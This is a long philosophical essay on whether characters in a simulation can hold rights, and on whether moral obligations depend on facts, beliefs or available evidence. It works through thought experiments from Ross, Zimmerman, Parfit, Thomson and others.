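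One of Wen's reasons is that simulators would want responsible inhabitants, because people work harder when they can take genuine credit for their achievements, such as finding a cure for cancer, and this helps the simulation serve its purpose. The argument is weak, because the inhabitants would work just as hard if they falsely believed they deserved the credit.

The other reason is better. Holding people responsible in ordinary life involves agents, actions, and a society whose members resent and appreciate one another, and a simulation can contain all of these. In a simulation of the twentieth century, for example, one simulated person could resent the simulated Hitler for his genocide. Wen treats these features as strong signs of responsibility, not proof of it, and so concludes only that if people in a physical world are responsible, people in a virtual one very probably are too.

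Responsibility isn't quite the same as obligation, since someone can breach an obligation and have a good excuse. But a simulated villager who can follow moral reasons and acts on his conclusions seems to meet the conditions for having obligations. If he murders his neighbour, he violates a right she has against him, just as he would if they both lived outside the simulation.

There may be an exception for direct interference. Suppose the operator rewrites a gentle villager at noon so that he kills his neighbour at one o'clock. Wen argues that hard-liners on both sides of the debate about manipulation will see no relevant difference between this and a simulation that is started and left to run. People who haven't taken a side may well see one, because the operator has bypassed the villager's judgement and used him as a weapon. The neighbour would then have a right against the operator, but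 none against the villager at one o'clock.

### When nobody can owe the obligation

If one person were left alive in a universe with no other moral agents, wolves or cold could kill her, but nobody could murder her. A sentient character might also live in a sealed simulation that no outsider can enter, observe or switch off, and whose only other occupants are scripted guards. It isn't obvious that either of them has a right not to be killed.

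The simplest answer is that neither does. Cohen observes that to understand a right fully, we must know whom it holds against. The last woman has no one to hold a right against, and such a right would be no use to her. On this answer, she lost her right when the only other survivor died on another continent, although nothing about her had changed. That may seem strange, but relations often end this way. She also stopped being anyone's neighbour at that moment.

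Still, if an astronaut landed tomorrow, he would owe it to her, from the moment he stepped out, not to kill her. This suggests a second answer, that her right corresponds to a conditional obligation on anyone who could act. Jonker's idea of a right against "whoever" becomes the executor works well when somebody is going to turn up. If nobody ever will, it is true that everyone who could kill her must refrain, but only because there is no such person, and for the same reason it is also true that everyone who could kill her may do so.

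To avoid this, the condition has to concern what *would* happen. If there were an agent who could kill her, he would owe it to her not to. That is true and substantive, but it describes only a hypothetical obligation. Similarly, Bernard would owe Alvin ten dollars if he borrowed it from him, but Alvin has no right to the money until Bernard borrows it.

The second answer works better for the sealed simulation if there are people outside it. Each of them can have an obligation now not to kill the character if they ever get in, and the character can have the matching right. As in the town of 1,000 people, they can all meet this obligation by staying where they are.

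The simulation probably had a maker as well. If he trapped a being that can suffer in a world full of armed guards, he may have wronged it, much as someone who buries a time bomb wrongs the person it kills a century later. The maker might be dead by the time a guard attacks. Nobody could then honour the character's right against him, but it would still make sense to say he had violated that right.

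The third answer, that she has moral status without a right, seems best for the last woman, because there are no outsiders and no maker for her to hold a right against. Her status explains why it is bad if the wolves get her, and why the astronaut would have an obligation to her if he came. The conditional claim that he would have one does not explain either by itself. On Raz's definition, she has a right only if her interest binds some *other* person, and she is the only person there is. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Raz that rights come before duties and would prefer to say that she has the right already, because her interest would be enough to bind anyone who arrived.

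The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call her status a right on the grounds that it would give her claims against other people if there were any. The case of the stranger in the alley doesn't depend on the answer, because the man in front of him understands what murder is and could put the knife down.

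## Does an obligation depend on what the agent is able to know?

The man in the alley can put the knife down, but he can't find out whether the stranger is simulated. Two participants in the discussion below *Ethical Zombies* disagreed about whether this kind of ignorance affects what a person ought to do. One imagined believing that he had been poisoned and was holding the antidote, when in fact he hadn't been poisoned and the pill in his hand was poison. He thought that taking the pill would be wrong, even though he couldn't know it. The other wanted a morality that people could know, because they have to act on their beliefs. He thought it was wrong to pull the trigger of a gun aimed at an innocent person without knowing whether it was loaded, because he judged actions by their expected outcomes rather than their actual ones.

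Many people will want to agree with both of them, but it's hard to find a view that allows this. If wrongness depends on the facts, it isn't wrong to pull the trigger of a gun that happens to be empty, and if it depends on the evidence, it isn't wrong to take the pill.

The first participant wanted morality to stay the same when the evidence changes. Suppose the evidence at noon suggests that a pill is an antidote, and the evidence at one o'clock suggests that it is poison. He thought that saying the pill was right to take at noon and wrong to take at one was no better than saying it turned from an antidote into poison in between. In his view, only the sensible decision changes. Someone watching a swimmer drown, for example, morally should go in if and only if the rescue will succeed, but it is sensible to go in if the chances are good enough. The other participant couldn't see the practical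 use of a morality that so often leaves people unable to know whether a choice is moral.

### Facts, beliefs and evidence

The first participant's view is a form of objectivism. In *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, Spelman defines objectivism as the view that a person's moral obligations don't depend on her beliefs or evidence. The English philosopher G. E. Moore defended it in 1912, and Peter Graham has done so since 2010.

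W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher, accepted objectivism in 1930 and illustrated it with a promise to return a book to a friend. A borrower who packs the book carelessly has done his duty if it arrives, while one who packs it carefully has not if the post loses it. Ross admitted that this result was curious, but tried to explain it by saying that the careless borrower does the right act and the careful one does the morally better act.

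By 1939 Ross had changed his mind. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*, he credits H. A. Prichard's 1932 lecture. Prichard imagined a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. On the objective view, the driver has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. If he slows down and finds the road empty, he should conclude that he was wrong to think he had to. Hardly anyone thinks this way about precautions. Prichard also argued that nobody can be certain what his actions will bring about, so on the objective view nobody could ever know that he had a particular duty.

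Prichard and Ross concluded that a person's obligations depend on what that person thinks. If a man thinks that someone nearby has probably fainted and that a shout would revive her, he ought to try to shout, whether or not she has fainted. They added "try" because they thought trying was the only part of an action fully up to the agent. A man might have become paralysed since he last moved his hand and not find out until he tried to move it again.

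Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, rejects both parts of this view. Trying isn't fully up to the agent either, since he might faint before he can try, and he can't try to do anything without having been born, which was outside his control. So if obligation required complete control, there would be no obligations at all. Making obligation depend on belief has worse consequences. A sincere fanatic would be obliged to commit the atrocity that he thinks best, and someone who never found any course of action fitting would have no obligations. People would also have little reason to investigate their duties conscientiously, because they would only need to consult their own opinions.

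Zimmerman instead defends an evidence-relative view, which he calls the Prospective View, in books published in 2008 and 2014. On this view, a person ought to do whatever gives her the best prospect of acting suitably, given the evidence available to her. A driver who believes for no good reason that the main road is clear still ought to slow down. Zimmerman accepts that it is hard to say what makes evidence "available". He also thinks that people can have an obligation to get better evidence. If someone neglects to do this, what she ought to do next still depends on the evidence she has now, not the evidence she would have had.

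The three views differ on the pill and the gun, but they differ less on many ordinary cases. A man who shoots someone with a gun he knows is loaded acts wrongly on all three views, unless he believes shooting is the best thing he could do.

### Wrong, or only blameworthy?

Moore's reply to cases like the side road was that if the driver doesn't slow down and nothing happens, he may well deserve blame, but it doesn't follow that he acted wrongly. Moore thought the probable outcomes of an act affect whether the agent deserves blame for it, but not whether it is wrong.

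Graham (2021) tentatively defends objectivism in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, using the same distinction. In his main example, Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark, and Chen is standing near the light switch. All of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping the switch will only turn on the light, but someone has connected it to a bomb that will kill twenty innocent people. Objectivism implies that it's wrong for Chen to flip the switch. Many people find this hard to believe, and some philosophers think this is enough to refute objectivism.

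Graham replies that Chen acts wrongly but is not to blame. He thinks blameless wrongdoing is common. If he takes your jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like his own, he violates your right that he not interfere with your property, but your indignation would be out of place. He even thinks Chen would be blameworthy if she *didn't* flip the switch. Her refusal would save twenty lives, but as far as she knows, she would be refusing Gomez a favour that was no burden to her.

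The jacket is a good example for objectivists, because Graham has to give it back when he discovers his mistake, and he will probably apologise as well. This suggests that he ought not to have taken it. But supporters of the evidence-relative view can also explain why he has to return it. They can say that he had no obligation to leave the jacket on its hook, and that his obligation to return it begins when he finds someone else's keys in the pocket.

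Objectivists need the distinction between wrongness and blameworthiness to explain why "I had no way of knowing" is usually a good defence. Sider (1995) points out in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations* that they can say it defends the agent against blame without showing that the act was permissible. He accepts that an act is blameworthy only if the agent could have known that it would be blameworthy, or something close to this, and he thinks that anyone who believes in undiscoverable obligations needs a principle of this kind.

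In 1939 Ross reasoned in the opposite direction. He thought the idea of failing in a duty strongly suggests that of deserving blame. The borrower who packs the book carefully doesn't deserve blame if the post loses it, so Ross concluded that he can't have failed in his duty. Zimmerman objects that this argument leaves no room for excuses. People often say that someone did the wrong thing but had an excuse, and Ross would have to say they are always confused.

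Objectivists can also use the distinction to say that, if the gun's chamber was empty, the gunman did nothing wrong by pulling the trigger but is very much to blame. It may seem odd to blame someone for an act that wasn't wrong, but the objectivist can reply that we blame him for being willing to risk killing an innocent person, which he showed whether or not the gun was loaded.

### Jackson's doctor

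Moore's reply works best for people who don't know that they are doing wrong. It fits less well with a case from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Feldman retells the case with a doctor named Jill, who has to choose between three treatments for her patient John.

Drug A will relieve John's illness but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose that a complete cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death 0, and that Jill's evidence makes B and C equally likely to be the cure.

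| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Drug B** | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Drug C** | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Jill clearly ought to prescribe drug A. But she knows that A isn't the best drug, because one of the other two drugs, B or C, would cure John completely. If she ought to do whatever is in fact best, then prescribing A is wrong, and she knows that too. Moore could say that she isn't to blame. This doesn't help Jill much, because a conscientious doctor doesn't do what she knows is wrong just because nobody would blame her.

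The case also shows that people shouldn't always do whatever is most likely to be best. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have a 50% chance.

On the evidence-relative view, Jill's obligation would change if her evidence improved. Let *p* be the probability that B is the cure. The expected value of prescribing B is 100*p*, which is more than 90 only if *p* is greater than 0.9. So if a laboratory test made her 95% sure that B was the cure, she ought to prescribe it, and she would have done what she ought even if it then killed John. An objectivist will find this as hard to accept as the rest of us find the claim that Jill ought not to prescribe A.

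Zimmerman adapts the case to a doctor who is driving to a patient. Route A takes 30 minutes. Of routes B and C, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but she doesn't know which. If the chances are equal, taking B or C means an average journey of 72.5 minutes, so she ought to take A. Zimmerman adds that if the difference between 25 and 30 minutes were a matter of life and death, the doctor ought to take B or C, but would have no obligation to take the fast one in particular.

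*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, reports a reply from Graham. He thinks a conscientious person cares about how grave a wrong is as well as whether she does wrong at all, so she will choose a minor wrong she is sure of over the risk of a much graver one.

Using the same numbers, we can measure how grave a wrong is by how far it falls short of the best option. Prescribing A falls short by 10 in either case. Prescribing B falls short by 0 if B is the cure and by 100 if it isn't, which is 50 on average. So Graham's conscientious doctor prescribes A as well. On this measure, she will always prescribe the drug with the highest expected value, because a drug's expected shortfall is the expected value of whichever drug is actually best minus its own expected value, and the first amount is the same whatever she chooses.

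This keeps objectivism from implying terrible advice for Jill, but Graham still has to say that she knowingly acts wrongly when she does exactly what a good doctor would do. The blog post objects that people don't usually think that wrongness comes in degrees. It would be more natural to say only that some options are morally preferable to others.

The post also argues that avoiding wrongdoing isn't what a conscientious person ultimately cares about. Suppose that tomorrow you will be able to help other people a lot, a little, or not at all, and your record suggests that you will wrongly choose to help only a little. Then you learn that, through no fault of your own, you may lose the power to help. If you lose it, doing nothing will be permissible, so you will have avoided a wrong, but a conscientious person would surely regret losing the chance to help. This seems right, though Graham uses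 "conscientious" more narrowly, for someone who is especially concerned not to do wrong and who needn't care about doing as much good as possible. The argument may show only that such a person isn't altogether admirable.

Another objection is that an objective theory can't guide people who don't know the facts. Graham compares objective moral theories with hedonism about well-being, the theory that how well a person's life goes depends on its pleasures and pains. This theory doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs or evidence, but a selfish person who accepts it can still use it under uncertainty, by working out how much pleasure each option might bring and then applying a reasonable rule for decisions under risk. Jill can do the same with an objective theory of morality. A critic might object that she is then relying on a decision rule as well as the theory. Graham answers that nobody can use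 a moral theory alone, because even one based on beliefs has to be combined with logic to yield advice.

Feldman also doubts that using expected value makes a moral theory more practical. Jill's case is simple because it stipulates the probabilities. A real doctor may be no better at estimating the chance of every possible outcome than she is at predicting which one will happen.

### Is the dispute only about words?

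If both sides would tell Jill to prescribe drug A, and neither would blame her for it, they may only be using the word "wrong" differently. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the word has several senses and that people need all of them. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out his definitions:

- An act is wrong in the **fact-relative** sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts.
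- It is wrong in the **belief-relative** sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true.
- It is wrong in the **evidence-relative** sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing that we held the beliefs our evidence decisively supports and that they were correct.

The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the differences with a case about poisoned candy. In each variation below, a woman gives a baby a piece of candy.

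| The woman's beliefs and evidence | The candy | Fact-relative | Belief-relative | Evidence-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it's safe, and has no reason to doubt it | Poisonous | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Thinks it's safe, but hasn't read the warning on the wrapper | Poisonous | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Thinks it's safe, but hasn't read the warning, which is a printing error | Safe | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
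| Thinks it's poisonous, for no good reason | Safe | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

If Parfit is right, two people who argue about whether the woman in the first row acted wrongly may not really disagree. One could mean that her act would be wrong for a fully informed person, and the other that nothing in her beliefs or evidence counted against it. Both would be correct. The argument about the pill might be resolved in the same way.

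Zimmerman thinks that distinguishing an objective "ought" from a subjective one only postpones the question. When someone asks what she ought to do, she is asking one thing. If we tell Jill that she objectively ought to prescribe B but subjectively ought to prescribe A, she will still want to know which drug to give John. Graham defends a different view but agrees with Zimmerman on this point, and he identifies the sense of "wrong" in dispute as the one that matters to a conscientious person deciding what to do.

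According to the blog post, this question probably has no single fixed answer. A bystander who knows that B is the cure can tell Jill that she ought to prescribe B. But a colleague who knows only a little more than Jill, having seen half of the test results, could also tell her what she "ought" to do, and he might name a drug that isn't the best. The bystander's advice therefore isn't clear evidence for objectivism. Each speaker seems to mean what Jill ought to do given the evidence that he considers relevant. The post suggests that both sides are partly right, because what a conscientious person ultimately cares about is objective, but she should decide what to do based on her evidence.

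The Philosophers' Magazine rejects the idea that a single sense of "wrong" would be enough if we added what it is relative to. On this idea, we could ask whether an act would be wrong given all the facts, given only what the agent believes, or given only her evidence. The article objects that the phrase "given only" doesn't make sense. Someone might say that, given only that a woman promised to do something, she ought to do it. But no world contains only the fact that she promised. She must have made the promise either freely or under duress, and this affects whether she ought to keep it.

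This is a good objection to isolating a single fact, but it doesn't seem to apply to evidence. When we ask what Jill ought to do given only her evidence, we ask which drug does best on average across all the possibilities her evidence leaves open. In each of those possibilities John is a complete person with a complete history, so the table of drugs doesn't require us to imagine a world in which only one fact is true.

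Even if the two sides agreed about which drug to prescribe, whom to blame and what would have been best, they could still disagree about what Jill owed John. She may have owed him the drug that would in fact cure him, or only the best choice she could make with her evidence. Parfit's distinctions help to state this question but don't answer it. The same question arises about what Chen owed the twenty people the bomb kills, and if rights match obligations, the answer also determines what rights these people had.

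### Obligations that nobody could discover

Some philosophers have argued for a stricter limit, that nobody has an obligation she can't know about. One argument for this starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". A burglar who doesn't know the combination of a safe can turn the dial to each of the correct numbers, but in an ordinary sense he can't open it. Andrić (2016) discusses an argument of this kind by Frances Howard-Snyder, who holds that people sometimes can't do what would be best because they don't know what it is. If so, they have no obligation to do it.

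*The misplaced if not erroneous nature of many obligation attributions* argues that what people know determines which options they have. One of its arguments is that people making decisions usually consider only the actions that they think they know how to perform or could learn to perform. This is probably true, but an option that someone hasn't considered may still be open to her. A man who panics at the scene of an accident and never thinks of calling an ambulance could still have called one.

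Zimmerman distinguishes more carefully between what someone can do and what he can do intentionally. Someone returning a book by courier may be able to choose, even intentionally, the firm that will deliver it in the best condition. But if he doesn't know which firm that is, he can't *intentionally* return the book in the best condition. Zimmerman thinks our direct obligations cover only what we can do intentionally, although he grants that this is controversial.

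Sorensen (1995), in *Unknowable Obligations*, offers a test case. You face two buttons, one that will destroy the city of Greensboro and one that will save it. You cannot know which is which, and if you do nothing, the city will be destroyed anyway. Sorensen answers that you ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city. The participant who defended the pill example had almost the same thought about a red button and a green one. He said that pressing the good button was the right thing to do, but that he didn't know how to do it.

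On the evidence-relative view, you ought to push one of the buttons, because each gives Greensboro a 50% chance and doing nothing gives it none. But you have no obligation to push the correct one, so you violate no obligation if you guess wrong. Sider bases the case for this verdict on Access, his name for the principle that an act is obligatory only if the agent can know that it is. If you push the wrong button, you have such a good excuse that the act hardly seems wrong. Sider doesn't fully endorse Access, because he is unsure whether all wrong acts are blameworthy, but he defends it against several of Sorensen's objections.

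One objection to Access is that people could escape their obligations by staying ignorant. Suppose a man inherits some money and suspects that the will requires him to give part of it to charity. He burns the only copy without reading it. He can no longer know that he has an obligation to donate, so according to Access he doesn't have one. Sorensen complains that people could greatly reduce their obligations simply by being incurious.

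Sider accepts, without finding it objectionable, that the man has no obligation to donate after he burns the will. Access doesn't imply that he had no obligation before he burned it, when he could still have read it, or that he was free to burn it. He did wrong in burning the will, not in keeping the money afterwards. Sider advises against the seemingly simpler view that someone has an obligation if they could have known about it at some time or other. Someone might have good reasons to put off reading the will for a day, and then lose it in an accident. She could have known about the obligation before the accident, but it seems wrong to hold her to it afterwards.

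Sorensen replies that the man could also keep himself ignorant of his obligation not to burn the will. Then there would have to be a further obligation not to do that, and so on without end. Bondar (2022) sets out the resulting argument in *Access and Unknowable Obligations*. If every obligation brings another obligation not to make the first one unknowable, people have infinitely many obligations. Access implies that they can know all of them, which seems impossible for a finite mind. Bondar answers that the higher obligations don't require anyone to learn anything new. A person who knows that he must not burn the will doesn't also need a theory about the levels of his obligations. Sider answers that nobody has described a case in which someone goes through many of these steps, and says he has no idea what the tenth would look like.

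Bondar reports another of Sorensen's objections. If someone can't know that he has any obligations at all, Access implies that he has none, which Bondar calls highly implausible. It's less implausible if he can't know because he doesn't understand moral reasons, since he would then be in the same position as a wolf.

The burnt will has a close parallel in a simulation. Suppose the designers give a visitor a file listing which characters can suffer, and he deletes it unread and goes hunting. It sounds much worse to say that he wronged someone only by deleting the file, and was then free to kill any character he liked, than to say that the heir may keep his money.

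The evidence-relative view doesn't imply this. The visitor can't know whether a particular character can suffer, but he has every reason to think that some of them can. If one character in twenty can suffer, then each time he kills a character for a little entertainment, he takes a 5% risk of killing a being that matters. He can know that he ought not to take that risk without knowing which characters can suffer, just as Jill can know that she ought not to prescribe B without knowing which drug is the poison.

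## Is a simulated character wronged by a killer who could not know it was simulated?

A visitor who deletes the list of conscious characters knows that he risks killing one. But everything the man in the alley could check indicates that the stranger is a person, so on an evidence-relative view, the man has an obligation not to kill the stranger. If the stranger was a lookalike with no experiences and nothing to lose, though, it's hard to see who the man could have owed this obligation to.

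Four statements about an agent, A, and a character, B, bring out the problem:

1. A owes B an obligation not to kill B exactly when B has a right against A that A not kill B.
2. If A's evidence overwhelmingly indicates that B is a person, A owes B an obligation not to kill B.
3. Only beings with moral status have rights.
4. B has no moral status, although A's evidence overwhelmingly indicates that B is a person.

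Each statement is plausible by itself, but they can't all be true. A's evidence indicates that B is a person, so A has an obligation to B not to kill him. By correlativity, B has a right against A. Only beings with moral status have rights, so B has moral status, which contradicts our starting supposition that he has none. Giving up any one of the statements removes the contradiction. This four-part formulation is new, although philosophers have published close relatives of it.

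### What it costs to give one up

Objectivists will say that what the man owed the stranger depended on what the stranger was. Since the stranger was a lookalike, the man owed him nothing. This fits how people think about debts. Suppose a forger sends a widow excellent evidence that her late husband borrowed £500 from a Mr Pym, whom the forger has invented. She will reasonably believe she owes Mr Pym £500, and it would be shabby of her to throw the letter away. But she doesn't owe him anything, because he doesn't exist.

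The drawback is that objectivism usually covers everything a person ought to do. It would then imply that the man did nothing wrong in the alley, though he may be very much to blame, and that Jill acts wrongly when she gives her patient the safe drug.

A narrower repair avoids this. Perhaps the man's evidence determines whether he ought to kill the stranger, while the facts determine whether he owes it to anyone not to. He ought to have held back, just as the widow ought to answer the letter, but he owed this to no one. The drawback is that if he had put the knife down, he would have done it for the stranger's sake, wrongly believing that he owed it to the stranger, and he could not have discovered his mistake. This seems acceptable, because people are often blamelessly wrong about whom they owe something to, as when a lender has died and the debt has passed to his daughter.

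The repair is easier to understand if the man has an obligation to whoever can be wronged, an idea Jonker's work suggested earlier. He ought to spare the stranger because his evidence indicates that the stranger can be wronged. But if he kills a lookalike that can't be wronged, he hasn't violated his obligation to anyone who can.

Someone might deny instead that the case can arise. If behaving like a person, or being treated as one by other people, is enough for moral status, then a stranger who talks, bleeds and begs has moral status and can't merely look like a person. Those views face the usual objections, and this reply only works when the killer's evidence comes from the character's behaviour or its place among other people. Suppose an escaping prisoner leaves a dummy under his blanket, and an enemy stabs it in the dark. The enemy has every reason to think he is stabbing a person, but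 the dummy has never done anything and nobody has a relationship with it. To rule out this case as well, moral status would have to come from the evidence itself. The dummy would then have a right not to be stabbed, which it would lose when someone turned on the light and saw what it was.

Another possibility is to reject the half of the correlativity thesis that says every directed obligation entails a right. The man would then have an obligation to the stranger although the stranger had no right. But it's unclear in what sense he would owe the stranger anything, since the stranger couldn't be wronged, had no standing to complain and could have no use for an apology. An obligation to such a being is hard to distinguish from an undirected obligation.

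The last way to avoid the contradiction is to apply Parfit's distinctions to rights and obligations. In the fact-relative sense, the man owed the stranger nothing and the stranger had no right. In the evidence-relative sense, the man owed it to the stranger not to kill him, because he would have owed him this if the world had been as his evidence indicated, and the stranger had a corresponding right. Rights and obligations match within each sense. On this diagnosis, the contradiction depends on switching senses, because the man's evidence gives the stranger only an evidence-relative right, while only a fact-relative right requires moral status.

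Distinguishing evidence-relative rights from fact-relative ones is logically consistent, but it gives an evidence-relative right even to the dummy under the blanket. Such a "right" is really a fact about the person with the knife. Calling it a right does no harm if we remember that having one doesn't make anything capable of being wronged. Whether the simulated character is wronged then depends entirely on the fact-relative sense. In practice, this approach agrees with the view that the facts determine what the man owed the stranger, and it adds a second set of terms for describing what he should have done.

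### When the scenery can suffer

The hidden person case reverses the problem. A player shoots an arrow at a guard on a wall, and all his evidence indicates that the guard is a scripted figure that matters no more than the wall. In fact the guard is conscious and was looking forward to the end of his shift. If obligations follow the evidence, the player owed him nothing, and by correlativity the guard had no right against the player. The four statements are consistent here, but they imply that a being with everything that normally gives someone a right can lack it because of the evidence available to someone else, which is hard to accept.

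The result becomes a contradiction if we add that every such being has a right against *everyone* not to be killed. Bruno (2025) derives a contradiction of this kind in *Perspectivism and Rights* (perspectivism is another name for the evidence-relative view). In one of Bruno's examples, a guest asks for a spoonful of sugar in her tea, and neither she nor her host knows that the sugar contains an undetectable poison. A perspectivist thinks the host ought to add the sugar, because facts the host can't discover give her no reason to do anything.

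Some rights, however, seem to hold against everybody regardless of what they know. Bruno's example is the right that other people not read your diary without your consent. By correlativity, everyone has an obligation to you not to read it. If an obligation always gives a person at least some reason to comply with it, everyone has a reason not to read it. Suppose someone finds the diary in a bookshop, bound like a published novel. According to perspectivism, the fact that it is your diary gives him no reason not to read it, because he cannot tell that it is yours. So a perspectivist has to give up at least one of three things: correlativity, the link between obligations and reasons, or rights that hold against everyone.

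The problem remains even if your right gives people only *some* reason to leave the diary closed, which other reasons can outweigh in an emergency. On the perspectivist's view, your privacy gives the man in the bookshop no reason at all, not even a weak one, and the player with the bow is in the same position.

### Day's End

Judith Thomson (not the Thompson of the Lombards and Schlombards) thought that a person can infringe a right without being at fault. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she describes a case she calls "Day's End", in which a man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch causes a small lightning flash next door, which badly burns his neighbour. The man isn't at fault, but Thomson holds that people have claims that others not cause them harm,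 and that he infringed his neighbour's claim by flipping the switch.

One of her reasons for this is that people infringe claims without fault in other situations. A manufacturer has promised 100 widgets to each of two companies and discovers, through no fault of his own, that he can make only 100 in time, so he will fail to give at least one company what he owes it. This example shows that infringing a claim doesn't require fault. But the manufacturer knows about both contracts, so it doesn't show that someone can infringe a claim when he has no way of knowing that he is doing so.

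Her second reason is better. If we knew about the coming flash and caught the man as he reached for the switch, it would be odd to tell him that flipping it would violate his neighbour's right if we told him what we know, but not if we kept it to ourselves. A warning seems to protect a right the neighbour already has rather than create one.

Thomson also asks how the neighbour could have a claim that the man not burn her *through his own fault* if she has no claim that he not burn her. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because some rights do work that way. A patient has a claim that her doctor not lie to her, but probably doesn't have a claim that everything the doctor tells her be true. The evidence-relative view is therefore coherent, and the dispute is about whether a right not to be killed resembles a right not to be deceived. The right not to be killed seems closer to a right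 that others not walk off with your jacket, which you would want back even from someone who took it by mistake.

Part of Thomson's case, as she makes clear, is a decision about how to use the word "ought". She uses it objectively throughout, and because she thinks a claim amounts to a constraint on what someone ought to do, she treats claims as objective too. A reader who uses "ought" differently isn't bound by that decision, but still has to address the warning.

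On Thomson's account, the guard on the wall had a claim against the player, and the player infringed it. The lookalike in the alley had no claim, or at least none based on harm, because nobody can harm it.

### Rights that follow the evidence

Zimmerman once leaned towards Thomson's view, until cases like Jackson's changed his mind. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) discusses an earlier case of Thomson's in which turning on a stove accidentally causes a neighbour's death. Thomson had said that the agent was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. These verdicts fit together awkwardly, because turning on the stove was all the agent did. By 1990 Thomson was willing to say that the man in the hallway ought not to flip the switch.

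In a chapter on risk and rights in *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that what we ought to do depends partly on the evidence available to us, and that rights correlate with obligations. The rights that others hold against us are therefore also "in part a function of the evidence available to us", as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book. He replaces the right not to be harmed with a right that others not impose risks on us when doing so breaches an obligation they owe to us. Risk here depends on the agent's evidence, so the man in the hallway imposed no relevant risk and violated no right, although his neighbour was burned.

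Conversely, and also surprisingly, the theory implies that Brenda may be justified in killing Alf in self-defence even though he poses no threat to her life, as long as her evidence indicates that his behaviour puts her in grave danger.

Applied to simulations, the theory implies that the guard had no right against the player. Its implications for the lookalike are less clear. Zimmerman's thesis concerns risks that others impose on *us*, and presumably only a being that matters can be one of us. If so, Zimmerman can deny that the lookalike had a right, but correlativity then requires him to say that the man in the alley owed his obligation to nobody. This is the narrower repair again, because whether the obligation is owed to anyone depends on the facts.

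In a review of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* that has the same title as the book, Littlejohn complains that Zimmerman privileges the agent's perspective over the victim's. In his main example, Mustard cooks dinner for his new neighbour, Plum. He has good evidence that the mushrooms he picked are safe, but they are poisonous and she becomes violently ill. Another neighbour, White, is just as ill from food poisoning that Mustard did not cause. Mustard has enough medicine for only one of them.

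Littlejohn thinks Mustard has a stronger duty to help Plum. If both duties came only from the general duty to help people in need, they would be equally strong, so Mustard's duty to Plum must be partly a duty to repair what he did to her. But on Zimmerman's view he did nothing to her that needs repair.

Zimmerman answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that White is as deserving as Plum, that Mustard is as innocent as Plum, and that someone who causes no injury may be just as careless as someone who does, yet not have to pay. Littlejohn replies that the comparison with White proves too much, because White would be just as deserving if Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, and nobody would then infer that Mustard owed Plum nothing extra.

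That reply seems right, but the example leaves room for doubt, since Mustard might owe Plum more because she was his guest. But if White had also been at the table and had eaten only the bread, which somebody else had contaminated, most people would probably still expect Mustard to treat Plum first. Thomson also doesn't rely on compensation. She thinks the man in the hallway infringed a claim but doesn't need to compensate his neighbour, since whether compensation is due depends partly on fault.

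*Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds cases aimed at Zimmerman's later book, which argues that obligations depend only on the agent's actual, justified beliefs. On this view, if you borrow a book and forget about it, the lender may lose her right to have it back. If prosecutors acting in good faith build a compelling case against an innocent defendant, he has no right to an acquittal. The reviewer finds the second result bracing but not implausible, and notes that Zimmerman doesn't think the defendant *deserves* to be punished.

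The worst case for the later view is a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and sincerely believes that their misery doesn't matter. The prisoners' rights against him then seem to depend on his appreciating the values he violates. A visitor who knows that the villagers suffer, but sincerely believes that simulated suffering doesn't matter, would be in the same position. An evidence-relative view can avoid this result if the relevant evidence includes the evidence that suffering matters, which is available even to people who don't draw that conclusion. The player who shot the guard is different because he wasn't ignoring any evidence. He made a factual mistake that moral reflection would not have corrected.

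Bruno also rejects evidence-dependent rights, because people's judgements about rights are more objective than their judgements about what someone ought to do. Bruno instead argues that rights and directed obligations depend on the facts and usually give people reasons, but can fail to do so when the agent is in no position to know about them. On this view, the guard had a right and the player had the matching obligation, but that obligation gave the player no reason to lower his bow.

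An obligation that gives no reason to comply sounds contradictory, and it cannot guide the player's decision. Bruno replies that it still entitles the right-holder to demand compliance and explains why the other party may owe an explanation or compensation afterwards. Both points apply to the guard. If he could make himself understood, he could demand that the player stop without first having to *acquire* the right to demand it by persuading the player. If he survived with an arrow in his shoulder, the player would owe him more than a passer-by would.

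### Mistaken self-defence

Philosophers have worked through a similar problem in much more detail, about people who injure someone they wrongly take for an attacker. Bolinger, in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, contrasts two cases:

- Dahlia is walking home at night when she sees Alex following her. He stops when she stops, and when she turns down an alley he rushes at her. She stuns him with a taser. He had only meant to scare her.
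- Dignitary hears from an extraordinarily reliable source that Alishan is an assassin, and that the only chance of survival is to disable him before he begins to attack. When Alishan comes over to shake hands, Dignitary tasers him. The source was wrong.

According to Bolinger, people widely agree that Dignitary, though blameless, seriously wrongs Alishan, but that Dahlia doesn't wrong Alex. The usual explanation of Alishan's case is that he did nothing to lose his right. These judgments count against the view that rights depend on the other party's evidence, because Dignitary's evidence was, if anything, better than Dahlia's.

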